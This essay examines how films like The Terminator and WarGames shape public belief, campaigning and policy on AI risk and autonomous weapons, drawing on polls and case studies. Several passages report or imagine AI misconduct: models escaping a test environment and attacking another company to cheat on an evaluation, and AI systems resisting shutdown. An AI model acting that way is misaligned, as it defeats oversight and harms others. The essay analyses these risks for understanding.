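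SmarterArticles concludes that the September warnings raised belief in the danger. They may have, but these polls can't show it because the later pollsters didn't repeat the earlier questions. Concern was already widespread before Coxon resigned. In an older survey of 20,810 adults, YouGov found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI causing the end of the human race. When YouGov asked in a separate survey about "a technology" rather than AI ending the human race, 41% were concerned and 45% were not.

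These results do not fit well with a strong version of the theory, in which most people hear such a warning, think of a film and dismiss it. At most about a fifth of Americans seem to reject the idea outright. Landymore reports that 22% of the Politico sample saw a very small risk or none.

A weaker version of the claim that science fiction makes AI risk seem unserious could still be true, because belief in the risk might be even higher if nobody had made *The Terminator*. The films may also have made some people laugh at the danger while introducing others to it.

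The polls are more informative about the claim that speakers lose standing. In the Politico poll, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they are saying, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. But 74% of respondents in Quinnipiac's survey had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many Americans must therefore distrust these leaders and still worry about the danger they describe. Distrusting the people who are building a powerful machine is an extra reason to fear it. People can thus find a warning credible even when they have little trust in the person giving it.

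Respondents who doubted the leaders also had few ways to say why. Politico's pollsters offered marketing as an explanation, but apparently not the possibility that science fiction had misled the leaders. Someone who thought the leaders were sincere but misled would probably have counted as believing them sincere.

Americans may not have the films' plots in mind when they answer these questions, either. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming humanity, as Skynet does in the Terminator films.

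### When a resemblance helps

The Cambridge headlines of 2012 made a research project sound like a film, but by September 2026 some journalists were presenting old films as serious predictions. Rivers, Nadworny and colleagues (2026) covered the history of killer AI in cinema for *Cineplexity*, the American broadcaster NPR's series on films. The headline ended "Hollywood saw it coming", and according to the summary these works of fiction "feel more real than ever". Here, the resemblance between the news and an old film makes the film look prophetic and the news look important.

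The most likely reason for the change is that people can now compare the films with real events. Hughes and Kitzinger's focus groups gave *Star Trek* credit for the flip phone because flip phones existed by then. An AI system escaping from its test environment may have made HAL seem more credible in the same way.

If so, the same film can strengthen whatever impression a listener already has. Someone who thinks a danger is absurd finds it more absurd when it resembles *The Terminator*, while someone who has just read about a real accident finds the film disturbing. Bingaman and colleagues found something similar. A picture of Skynet was associated with low support for AI only when it appeared beside a threatening text. This would also explain how Ball and the people he criticises can both find supporting examples.

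However, one item from a series about films is weak evidence. The series' makers had an obvious reason to present old films as newly relevant, and nobody measured whether listeners took AI more seriously afterwards. A film can also feel more real without making any particular warning more believable.

### Belief without priority

A person who tells a pollster that AI may destroy humanity might soon forget about it. The best evidence of this is The Argument's survey of 3,008 registered voters, which compared what people believed with what they considered important. While 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Exactly a quarter of all voters believed in the danger but didn't name AI as a top issue.

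These figures imply that people who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than others to call it a top issue. Of all voters, 27% believed in the danger and 25% believed in it without ranking AI highly, so only about 2% did both, or roughly 7% of believers. About 4% of voters ranked AI highly without believing in the danger, which is roughly 5% of the 73% who were not believers. The published figures are rounded, so the true gap could be somewhat larger or smaller.

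Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. He compares it to the end of the constitutional right to abortion in the United States. Ending that right was unpopular in advance, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ruled. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with him, worries that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters in the same way.

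Fiction might contribute to the gap if people think of the danger as something that happens in films. But there are other explanations. Some people think the danger is a century away, as many of the Hungarian students did. Others may think politicians can't do anything about it, or may be more worried about paying next month's rent. Some probably had no opinion until the pollster asked for one.

SmarterArticles makes the same point from people's behaviour. About 300 people joined a march in London in February 2026 that its organisers called the largest protest ever specifically about AI safety. The post also notes that many people who fear AI use it every day. In the October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov survey, 58% of adults had used a chatbot, and 85% of those users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful.

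Whether people march against AI or stop using chatbots is a poor measure of how seriously they take its risks. Hardly anyone marches against heart disease, and one person giving up a chatbot does not make humanity any safer. People who worry about climate change still drive to work because they have to. SmarterArticles also points out that Gallup's list of 16 national worries in March 2026 did not include AI, but this mostly reflects Gallup's choice of questions, since respondents could only pick from the list.

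Polls that ask directly about AI risk are more useful. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in a September 2026 survey, 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, a gap of 24 percentage points between Democrats and Republicans. The gaps between Harris voters and Trump voters in the Politico poll were smaller, at 10 points on whether AI posed at least a moderate risk to humanity (70% and 60%) and 14 points on whether to pause development (58% and 44%).

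The comparison is rough, because the groups and questions differ, and "the risks of AI" include scams and lost jobs. But it suggests that political loyalty affects how seriously people take AI more than it affects whether they think the worst could happen. Films are unlikely to have caused the partisan difference, since Democrats and Republicans have presumably seen much the same ones. Trump's dismissal of the danger is a more plausible cause.

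Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) quotes an October 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said that the Trump administration and Congress weren't serious enough about AI risks, and that they wanted new regulations. This suggests that the public doesn't regard the whole subject as entertainment, even if few people would change their vote over it.

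Researchers could better measure how seriously people take AI risk by finding out what they are willing to give up. Quinnipiac's pollsters did this to some extent, and 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development. But respondents gave up nothing by agreeing to a delay in a survey. Researchers could instead give participants a small payment and let them keep it or donate part of it to AI safety research, or ask them to divide a fixed public budget between AI, pandemics and nuclear war. If people gave less to AI than to a pandemic they considered equally likely and equally deadly, resemblance to fiction would be one possible reason. Researchers could then test that explanation by adding or removing a reference to a film.

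To learn whether experts avoid the subject to protect their reputations, researchers would also have to ask scientists privately how seriously they take the danger and how seriously they think their colleagues take it. If most said they were worried but believed their colleagues would laugh, fear of ridicule could be keeping them quiet even though few of them found the subject ridiculous.

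## Has science fiction helped or hindered campaigners and governments?

Charli Carpenter, who tested the phrase "killer robots" on the American public, has also studied whether professionals avoid a subject because it sounds like fiction. She looked at autonomous weapons, not rogue AI. For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), she interviewed leading campaigners and observed key campaign events while taking part in them. This is the best-documented case, and it covers both the years when disarmament groups avoided the subject and the years when they took it up.

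### An embarrassing subject

Between 2007 and 2010 a few scientists warned about weapons that would choose their own targets, and in 2009 some of them founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The large disarmament groups had the money and diplomatic contacts to run a campaign, but Carpenter found that they avoided the issue because such weapons seemed like science fiction.

Disarmament groups need diplomats and military lawyers to take their reports seriously, so the giggle factor gave each group a reason to wait for a more respected one to go first.

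People who say that something "seems like science fiction" may mean that it is silly or only that it hasn't happened yet. The campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs had begun with people who had lost limbs, whereas autonomous weapons had no known victims. Many of the same groups were also busy with cluster bombs, which governments agreed to ban in 2008. Some of them may have called autonomous weapons science fiction when they meant that the subject could wait. Campaigners can answer that objection with evidence, which is less useful against ridicule.

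### Killer robots and legal language

In 2012 two organisations took up the issue of autonomous weapons in very different language. Article 36, a small British group named after the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are legal, used dry legal language. The far larger Human Rights Watch deliberately chose a more vivid phrase for the title of its November report, *Losing Humanity: The Case against Killer Robots*.

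The phrase "killer robots" brought Human Rights Watch record attention, but the coverage included pictures of the Terminator, which the organization did not want. Reporters could grasp the issue from the two words, and picture editors already had a photograph to go with them. In 2013 *The Economist* published a blog post called "Terminator or Robocop?" When governments met at the United Nations in May 2014, a *Wall Street Journal* blog ran the headline "Judgment Day for Killer Robots", a pun on the subtitle of the second *Terminator* film.

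The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that includes both organisations, began its public work in April 2013. From then on, journalists wrote about "killer robots", while diplomats discussed "lethal autonomous weapons systems" and borrowed the phrase "meaningful human control" from Article 36. The label "killer robots" hardly changed public opinion in Carpenter's survey, so it was probably useful mainly for getting editors to cover a treaty negotiation at all.

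### Taking the fiction out

Campaigners couldn't stop people from thinking of films, but they found that they could briefly admit that their subject resembles one and then turn to evidence. This technique is called *de-science-fictionalisation* because it reverses the process that makes a real issue seem like fantasy. A campaigner asked about the Terminator, for example, might agree that everyone thinks of it and then mention the armed sentry robots that South Korea has tested on its border with North Korea.

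Briefly acknowledging the film helps because listeners will otherwise keep thinking about it, and because it shows that the speaker knows how the subject sounds. Moving on quickly to the evidence helps too, since a campaigner who argues at length that the weapons are nothing like the Terminator spends the interview discussing the Terminator. The technique depends on having evidence, and campaigners had much more of it in 2012 than in 2007.

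Some campaigners went further and used the films to get attention. When the *RoboCop* remake reached cinemas in February 2014, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who coordinated the campaign, wrote a post called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages". In May, a few days before governments met in Geneva, she published another called "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots".

Opponents used the same association against the campaign, accusing it of exploiting fears from Hollywood. A Forbes article of February 2013 was titled "Fear and the Killer Robot Meme". Attributing opposition to these weapons to films lets people avoid the legal questions, such as whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian or who is responsible when it makes a mistake.

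Other opponents of a ban had arguments that did not depend on films. The roboticist Ronald Arkin thought that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers, since a machine doesn't panic or take revenge. That is a serious reason to hesitate over a ban. But it also relied on technology that did not exist, so Arkin was open to the same charge of speculating about future machines as the campaigners were.

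### The question the campaign left out

Campaigners avoided what Carpenter's account calls the "Skynet" question of whether such weapons could escape human control altogether and turn against humanity. They did so because raising it would have revived the association with science fiction that they were trying to remove.

The campaigners also didn't need a machine uprising to make their case. A weapon that works as its designers intended could still mistake a farmer with a spade for a soldier with a rifle, and a court might find nobody to hold responsible. Those objections apply even to quite simple machines. Adding an uprising would have made the campaigners' argument easier to attack without strengthening the legal case.

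The omission has lasted. Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute campaigns on the risk that AI will escape human control, but when he criticised governments in Geneva in November 2026, the complaint reported in the news was that the weapons "enable atrocities". People who warn of rogue AI can't copy this part of the campaign's strategy, because they would have to leave out the risk they want to discuss.

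### What changed minds

According to Carpenter, disarmament professionals changed their minds because of drone casualties and real weapons programmes, not films. The drones of that period had remote pilots, so they were not autonomous weapons. But they had killed civilians, which gave the subject the human victims it had lacked. It was also easy to see that the next step might be to remove the pilot.

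The weapons programmes showed that governments were interested in taking that step. Two days after Human Rights Watch published its report, the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. Once the Pentagon had a policy on the subject, officials could hardly dismiss it as science fiction.

This suggests that the giggle factor delayed a campaign for several years but stopped holding it back once there was evidence. It is a single case, though, and several things changed at once. Human Rights Watch had a good reputation as well as a memorable phrase, and both may have helped to bring in the other groups. There was no second campaign with the same evidence and a less memorable name to compare it with, so we can't tell whether the phrase "killer robots" sped the campaign up or whether the drones would have been enough.

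Interviews are also limited as evidence, because people who avoided a subject five years earlier may give the reason that sounds best now. "It seemed like science fiction" is less awkward to admit than "we thought it would not raise money". Carpenter's observations at campaign events are better evidence of how campaigners talked after they started than of why they hadn't started sooner.

### From London to Geneva

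Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. A conference in December 2021 failed to agree on steps towards new law. In a press release, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots blamed a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, that were investing in the weapons and using the consensus rule against the majority. In 2023 governments told a group of experts to report by 2026, but allowed it only ten days of meetings a year. Stop Killer Robots (2023) complained that this kept the ambition of the talks low.

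The experts finished in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), other governments had weakened the experts' final report, but a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November, after a week of talks in Geneva, countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The conference chair described this as starting to draft an international instrument, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

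Governments did not decide whether the rules would be binding. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate". The UN's head of disarmament called it a significant achievement but accepted that people could view it positively or negatively.

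The giggle factor is probably not slowing the talks now. The states that resist binding rules include some of the most active developers of the weapons, so they can hardly regard them as fantasy. ABC News attributes their position to a wish for fewer restrictions. The campaign has also kept its vivid name without driving diplomats away, and about half the world's governments support a treaty on the weapons. News agencies still use "killer robots" in headlines, as in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

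The evidence on autonomous weapons has also changed. In *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that they are "no longer a distant threat". Activists told ABC News that drones able to strike targets on their own had already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. Calling the subject science fiction, as a disarmament group did in 2008 when such weapons hardly existed, would now mean ignoring reports of their use in combat.

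### WarGames and the directive of 1984

Campaigners spent years trying to get governments to disregard films, but there are well-known stories of films that pushed a government to act. Such a story would be convincing if it had a source who was there, if the film came before the government acted, and if there were reason to think the government would not have acted anyway.

The best of these stories is about *WarGames* (1983). A teenager looking for computer games breaks into the machine at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America. He starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war, and the computer, which controls the missiles, tries to play it with real ones. Norbert Wiener had a similar worry in 1960, that a machine would sacrifice the country it was meant to defend in order to win a war game.

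Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, uses interviews with participants and documents in the Reagan Library to describe how President Reagan responded to the film. Reagan watched it at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about nuclear arms talks, he described the plot to his advisers and 16 members of Congress, some of whom tried not to smile. He then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than the president thought.

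Fifteen months later, Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications, which Kaplan considers a direct result of the film. The dates fit, but the government had been working on the problem for much longer.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1967 | Willis Ware, a computer engineer at the RAND Corporation, warns that outsiders could break into shared computer networks |
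| September 1976 | President Ford's administration tells the National Security Agency (NSA) to help protect private communications from Soviet interception |
| November 1977 | President Carter's administration issues a directive on protecting telecommunications |
| January 1981 | The Defense Department sets up a Computer Security Center |
| 4 June 1983 | Reagan watches *WarGames* |
| 8 June 1983 | Reagan puts his question to Vessey |
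| 29 August 1983 | A working group meets for the first time to rewrite the 1977 directive |
| 6 September 1983 | The group receives a draft that covers computers as well as telecommunications |
| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs the new directive |

*In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications* (Aftergood, 2012) describes the order from the Ford years. The two entries for the working group come from a declassified draft of the directive, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), and the note a CIA official attached to it. According to the note, a member of the National Security Council's staff had convened the group to rewrite Carter's policy. Neither the film nor the president's question appears in the note.

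The rival explanation is therefore that officials were replacing an old policy, as new administrations often do, and would have done so without *WarGames*. The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), the final text, partly supports this. It replaces the 1977 directive and explains that the distinction between telecommunications and computing had begun to disappear. Anyone revising a policy on telephones and radio in 1983 would have had to consider computers.

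But the CIA note also says that including computers "significantly" changed the scope of the policy, and calls the NSA's larger role controversial. Officials were arguing about an addition that concerned the subject of the president's question, and the group first met less than three months after he asked it. The film may well have hastened the revision or made it easier for officials to include computers, but it is much less likely to be the reason the directive exists.

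Mark Weinberg, one of Reagan's press aides, was at the screening. In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies*, he says that Reagan watched films for entertainment, and denies that they changed his policy on nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union. Weinberg was not talking about computer security, and he agrees that *WarGames* stayed on the president's mind, though his remarks are sometimes quoted to dispute the whole story.

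*WarGames* may also have influenced Congress. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from the film while considering the first federal laws against hacking, which passed in 1984, and that they treated it as a realistic picture of the threat. But in the summer of 1983 the FBI had also caught a group of young hackers from Milwaukee who had broken into dozens of computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory. Legislators could have acted on that case alone, though a film clip made it easier to explain.

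### How an old warning reached the president

The two screenwriters of *WarGames*, one of whom lived near RAND, were unsure whether anyone could really telephone a military computer. They asked Willis Ware, who had helped to design software for NORAD's computer. Kaplan reports that Ware told them officers who wanted to work from home at weekends sometimes left a connection open. The film that worried Reagan thus contained a warning that Ware had been giving, with little effect, since 1967.

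Reagan used the film as a reason to ask a question, not as evidence, and relied on experts for the answer. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who prepared Vessey's reply, had worked at the NSA and knew that it had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications, so he assumed that others could do the same to the United States. If Latham had found the plot impossible, the matter would probably have ended there.

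Rank also made a difference. The members of Congress who hid their smiles in June 1983 had the same reaction that kept disarmament groups from working on autonomous weapons, but a general cannot laugh off a question from the president. A junior analyst who described the plot of a teenage comedy-thriller at the same meeting would have been taken less seriously.

*WarGames* had a second theme, the danger of giving a machine control of nuclear weapons. James Hartinger, the general in charge of NORAD, met the screenwriters and liked this part best, because the Pentagon kept pressing him to take people out of the process to save time. But Reagan's directive deals with spies, terrorists and criminals who break into computers, and does not mention machines that make their own decisions. So the best example of a film that led a government to act concerns the danger from hackers, even though the film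 is also about AI.

### Mission: Impossible and the order of 2023

Forty years later another president, Joe Biden, watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain is a rogue AI called the Entity. Fortune (2023) reported that the film helped to inspire Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023. Among other things, the order required the leading developers to share the results of their safety tests with the government.

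Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, is a good source because he watched the film with Biden. But his words support a much weaker claim than Fortune's. He told the Associated Press that if Biden had not already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film. Reed was joking, and he assumed the president was already worried.

The dates do not support the claim either. The film opened on 12 July 2023, 110 days before the order, and the Associated Press said only that Biden watched it "one weekend". A photograph with Boak and O'Brien's *Biden signing new AI order* (2023) shows him speaking about AI at the White House on 21 July, nine days after the film opened, so AI was already on his agenda by the time most people could have seen the film.

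Biden's briefings on AI could also explain his concern. According to the Associated Press story carried by News 12, his science advisers devoted two meetings to AI and his Cabinet discussed it at two more. He had seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software that can imitate a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed described him as "impressed and alarmed". These demonstrations gave him reason enough to worry about AI without seeing a film. The Entity may have added to his unease, but there is no sign that it changed the executive order.

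Unlike Reagan, Biden is not known to have asked anyone whether the plot was realistic. Reed's remark made the news because journalists like the idea that Tom Cruise influenced the White House. Many more people probably read about the film than about the four meetings.

### Asteroids

The third claim matters most to people who defend the comparison with fiction, because it is about a danger to all of humanity. skluug, who wants campaigners to accept that AI risk is like *The Terminator*, quotes an interview in which the philosopher Toby Ord explains how the search for dangerous asteroids won political support. Ord says that two 1998 films about objects from space on course to hit the Earth, *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, "made quite a splash in the public consciousness". He says that this coincided with support from both American parties, and that the search has since achieved much of its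 purpose.

Ord gives the films only part of the credit. He first mentions a comet's collision with Jupiter in July 1994, when astronomers watched the fragments leave dark marks in the planet's atmosphere, some as large as the Earth. People who had considered such impacts a fantasy could now see photographs of one. The collision came four years before the films, so it is a strong rival explanation for both the political support and the films themselves.

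Official interest was older still. In 1990 Congress asked NASA to study how to find asteroids that might hit the Earth. The resulting 1992 report, *The Spaceguard Survey*, took its name from a fictional warning system in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, who also wrote *2001: A Space Odyssey* with Stanley Kubrick. The scientists evidently did not fear that a name from science fiction would make their proposal look silly. In 1998 NASA set itself the goal of finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids larger than a kilometre within ten years. Such a goal takes years to prepare, so the films could at most have helped at the end.

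David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine that the scientific advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" around asteroid and comet impacts. He said the subject was taken more seriously afterwards and even led to public hearings. The advisers hoped film would make their subject respectable, whereas the disarmament groups feared the opposite. Kirby's evidence is good on what the advisers intended but weaker on what they achieved, because a comet's collision with Jupiter had already given people a reason to take impacts seriously.

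Still, the films did no obvious harm. In *Armageddon*, NASA trains a team of oil drillers to land on an asteroid and blow it up with a nuclear bomb, a plot at least as far-fetched as most of *The Terminator*. Politicians still paid for telescopes to search for asteroids, which suggests that a far-fetched film isn't enough to discredit a danger.

Skluug mentions that Ord is not optimistic about repeating this success with other risks, and asteroids are an easier cause to campaign on than AI. Astronomers can photograph an asteroid and calculate its path decades ahead, while researchers disagree about whether superintelligence would be dangerous. Searching for asteroids also costs little and has no powerful opponents, because no company profits from asteroid impacts. Even if *Deep Impact* helped the astronomers, a film about AI would face much more resistance.

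### Terminators at the Pentagon

A film may also affect a government because officials use it to describe the future to one another, even if nobody asks whether its plot could come true. *How science-fiction tropes shape military AI* (Reynolds, 2023) gives examples from American defence officials. In 2016 General Paul Selva, the second most senior officer in the US armed forces, spoke of a "Terminator conundrum", the problem of how people would know what was in the mind of a machine that could kill. Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do "if our competitors go to Terminators" and those machines made faster decisions, even bad ones.

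Reynolds sees two dangers in this way of talking. Officials who are thinking about Terminators may overlook less dramatic uses of AI that already affect who lives and dies, such as software that sorts surveillance data and suggests targets. The company Palantir had recently said that Ukraine was using its software this way. Reynolds also thinks the image encourages an arms race, because no side wants to be without Terminators if the other might have them, and faster development starts to look like the only safe choice.

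The second danger is that the same film can frighten a campaigner into demanding a ban and an official into demanding a bigger budget, while both assume that the machines will work. Filmmakers have no reason to question this, because a weapon that breaks down or shoots at the wrong side would make a poor villain, but real weapons can do both. The computer scientist David Parnas raised this kind of doubt in 1985, when he resigned from a panel advising on Reagan's missile defence plan, popularly known as "Star Wars", because he did not think its software could be trustworthy.

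Reynolds shows how officials talk, which is weaker evidence of what they decide. Work's question would be just as pressing if he had said "faster weapons" instead of "Terminators", since a rival that can fire first has an advantage whatever its machines are called. He also allowed that the machines' decisions might be bad. To show that the film influenced policy, someone would need to find a programme that officials approved or rejected because of an assumption taken from it. Autonomous weapons have now reached the battlefield, so officials who worry about them are no longer overlooking the present, as they arguably were in 2023.

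Reynolds also cites John Shanahan, an Air Force general who testified to Congress about military AI. Shanahan complained that "nobody believes it yet" because so few people had seen the technology work, and said that people had to believe it was real "and not just science fiction". He wanted the armed forces to use more AI, while the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted to restrict it, but both tried to overcome disbelief by showing people the machines.

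## Should people who warn about AI mention the films or avoid them?

People who warn about superintelligence have no such machine to show doubters, and journalists ask them about *The Terminator*. Some recommend rejecting the comparison between their warnings and the film, some recommend accepting it, and others would admit the resemblance in a sentence and move on to evidence. A fourth approach is to change the pictures and stories the public knows, so that the question comes up less often.

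### Rejecting the comparison

Kelsey Piper rejected the comparison with the films on *The Weeds* in 2021, saying that science fiction had "sort of damaged" work on AI risk because people who imagine robots that hate humanity will find the subject ridiculous. She preferred a comparison with the cigarette company Philip Morris. Dylan Matthews also rejected the film comparison in Vox, under the headline "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier."

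The case for rejecting the comparison with films is strongest when the audience is busy professionals. One of skluug's readers, quoted in *Followup on Terminator*, pointed out that many messages reach people who have to decide quickly whether an idea is worth considering, and that many engineers and policy staff are already sceptical. They may also suspect that the speaker got the idea from a film. Drezner, in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people concerned about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times".

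But skluug points out that if someone says AI risk is not like *The Terminator* and then describes something that sounds exactly like it, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or whether the speaker is hiding something. Piper's alternative, a company that sells a product it knows to be harmful, avoids this problem only by describing a different danger. It is a reasonable model for a careless AI developer, but it leaves out the possibility that an AI, unlike a cigarette, could resist attempts to ban it.

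Opponents of regulation also reject the comparison with *The Terminator*. In *Domination*, Butterick describes a US congressman who argued for light regulation by saying that AI might do serious harm, but not through "an army of evil robots" that conquers humanity. Butterick agrees that such an army is unlikely, but only because an AI that fought humans would have simpler methods that take fewer resources. A voter who hears a worried researcher and a relaxed congressman dismiss the film may not notice that they disagree.

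Speakers also cannot control how editors present their warnings. Quillette's *The Apocalyptic Threat from Artificial Intelligence Isn’t Science Fiction* (2020) appeared above a still from *Star Trek* whose caption called the murderous space probe shown a "chilling symbol" of what AI might become.

Speakers who distance themselves from the films often add that AI is not conscious. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) suggests that this can reassure the people they want to warn. The institute, which studies how to talk about social issues, tested explanations of AI in surveys, focus groups and interviews. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over, but they seemed reassured after reading that it has no consciousness.

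The institute welcomed this result because it wants people to think about bias and about who controls AI. Its toolkit for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), advises them not to describe AI as having intentions of its own. But people who warn about rogue AI have reason to be careful with the same sentence. Omohundro's chess robot resists its owner without being conscious, so a listener who is reassured because AI isn't conscious has drawn the wrong conclusion. The evidence that people are reassured came from focus groups and interviews, so it doesn't show how common the reaction is.

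### Accepting it

In *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022), skluug imagines being asked Piper's question and answering, "Yes. That is for real." The time travel isn't real, but people may one day build an AI more powerful than humans, and it may not share our goals. Anyone who has seen the film already understands this risk, so skluug sees no reason to begin by making them feel stupid.

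Skluug thinks that most people who reject the comparison do so because the film seems silly and they don't want to seem silly too. Skluug calls this dishonest, because a speaker should care first about whether a statement is true. Skluug also calls it short-sighted, because people find the plot silly largely because an AI exterminates humanity, which is what the speaker is about to say could happen. Skluug thinks it is better to admit cheerfully that the idea sounds crazy and then stand by it.

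Matthew Yglesias, who had put the question to Piper, sided with skluug a month later in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*. He attributes the disagreement to how people remember the films. Those who saw them once, twenty years ago, remember an android in a leather jacket, but the part that resembles AI risk happens mostly off-screen, when Skynet starts a nuclear war. Yglesias accepts that Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is a better introduction, but says few people will read it and admits that he skimmed it himself.

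Yglesias also thinks the films are right about the politics. In the second film, the heroine tries to prevent the war by destroying one company's research. The third reveals that she only delayed it, which he finds realistic because rival armed forces would go on developing such systems. A speaker who rejects the comparison with the films gives up a well-known illustration of why stopping one laboratory may not be enough.

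Yglesias also argues, less convincingly, that because AI researchers who see no danger complain about the films, researchers who do see danger should embrace them. But people can dislike a film because it is misleading, and someone worried about AI has as much reason to object to that as anyone else.

Skluug later withdrew part of the charge of dishonesty as too idealistic, because whether one thing is "like" another is a matter of opinion and a speaker with thirty seconds can't explain every similarity and difference. Skluug also accepted that the comparison might attract some audiences and put off others. The original advice was about speaking to the general public, whose support governments would need before spending heavily on AI safety. But public interest in climate change followed agreement among experts, and skluug concedes that expert agreement may have to come first with AI too.

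The main evidence that accepting the comparison works is one person's experience. Aryeh Englander, who commented on skluug's post, said that thinking of the Terminator didn't usually make AI risk less plausible to people, especially if he pointed out the differences straight away. He said it made the danger feel more real and less like a thought experiment. This fits the polls, in which many Americans take the danger seriously despite the films. But some listeners may have thought his concerns came from films and been too polite to tell him.

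### Admitting it and moving on

Campaigners against autonomous weapons learned to admit the resemblance to films briefly and then turn to real weapons. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the closest anyone has come to trying this with AI risk. In a dial test, people turn a dial while they listen to a script, so researchers can see how they react to each passage. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026 with groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

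The first-round script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, the full story of the attack on Hugging Face came out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with it. In the new script, Engagious also acknowledged the "science fiction" and "Hollywood" nature of AI risk.

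Participants in the second round mentioned *2001*, *The Terminator*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but this did not lead them to dismiss the danger. Most had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect".

This should reassure anyone who fears that the word "Hollywood" will end the conversation. But it doesn't show that the admission helped, because Engagious added the admission and the attack at the same time and did not assign people to the two scripts at random. The attack may account for all of the persuasion, and the script might have worked even better without mentioning Hollywood.

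In the first round, participants supported all six policies Engagious presented, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch". A campaigner who wants only these policies may therefore not need to win an argument about extinction or *The Terminator*.

Speakers who move on to evidence need a recent event to describe, and that event will always be smaller than the danger. A listener can believe every detail of the attack on Hugging Face and still think extinction is a fantasy, so speakers also have to explain why a more capable system would be harder to stop.

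### Answering a journalist

Suppose a journalist asks a researcher, "Is this like *The Terminator*?" A researcher who rejects the comparison could answer: "No. I'm worried about software that pursues a goal we gave it and works around anyone who gets in the way. It could do that without a robot body or guns, and without hating us."

This answer corrects two common mistakes in a few seconds. But it is also a fair description of Skynet, so a journalist who knows the film may ask what the difference is. An editor may shorten the answer to "AI is not like *The Terminator*, says expert", which most readers would take as good news.

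A researcher who accepts the comparison to *The Terminator* could say, "Yes, it's like the part where people try to switch off a computer and it fights back, though not the time travel or the robot assassin. Nobody knows how to guarantee that a very powerful system would let us switch it off."

The listener understands at once how serious the danger is supposed to be, and nobody can accuse the researcher of dodging the question. But the published quotation may include only the first word of the answer. The answer also gives sceptics no new reason to believe the claim, and they can easily reply that the researcher got the idea from a film.

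The researcher could admit the resemblance and move on by saying, "I know how it sounds. But in July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and attacked another company to cheat on an evaluation. Nobody had told them to do that. I'd like us to understand why before we build something much more capable."

The journalist now has an event to check and perhaps a better story than the film. But the researcher has not said whether the film is right, and readers may conclude that the danger is hacking. If readers learn elsewhere that engineers had left a route to the internet open, they may feel the researcher should have mentioned it.

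The last answer is the best of the three for most audiences, because it is the only one that gives the listener a reason to believe the warning. It would be better if it began by saying which part of the film is relevant. Yglesias does something similar in a sample conversation about the job of an AI safety researcher. The researcher answers the question about *The Terminator* with "Basically!", sets aside the androids with shotguns, and agrees that the remaining worry is "definitely weird".

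### Other pictures and other stories

The group Better Images of AI tries to change how AI is illustrated by offering editors a library of alternatives to the humanoid robot. Chubb's *Expert views about missing AI narratives* uses one of these images, by the artist Alan Warburton, under a licence that lets anyone reuse it with credit.

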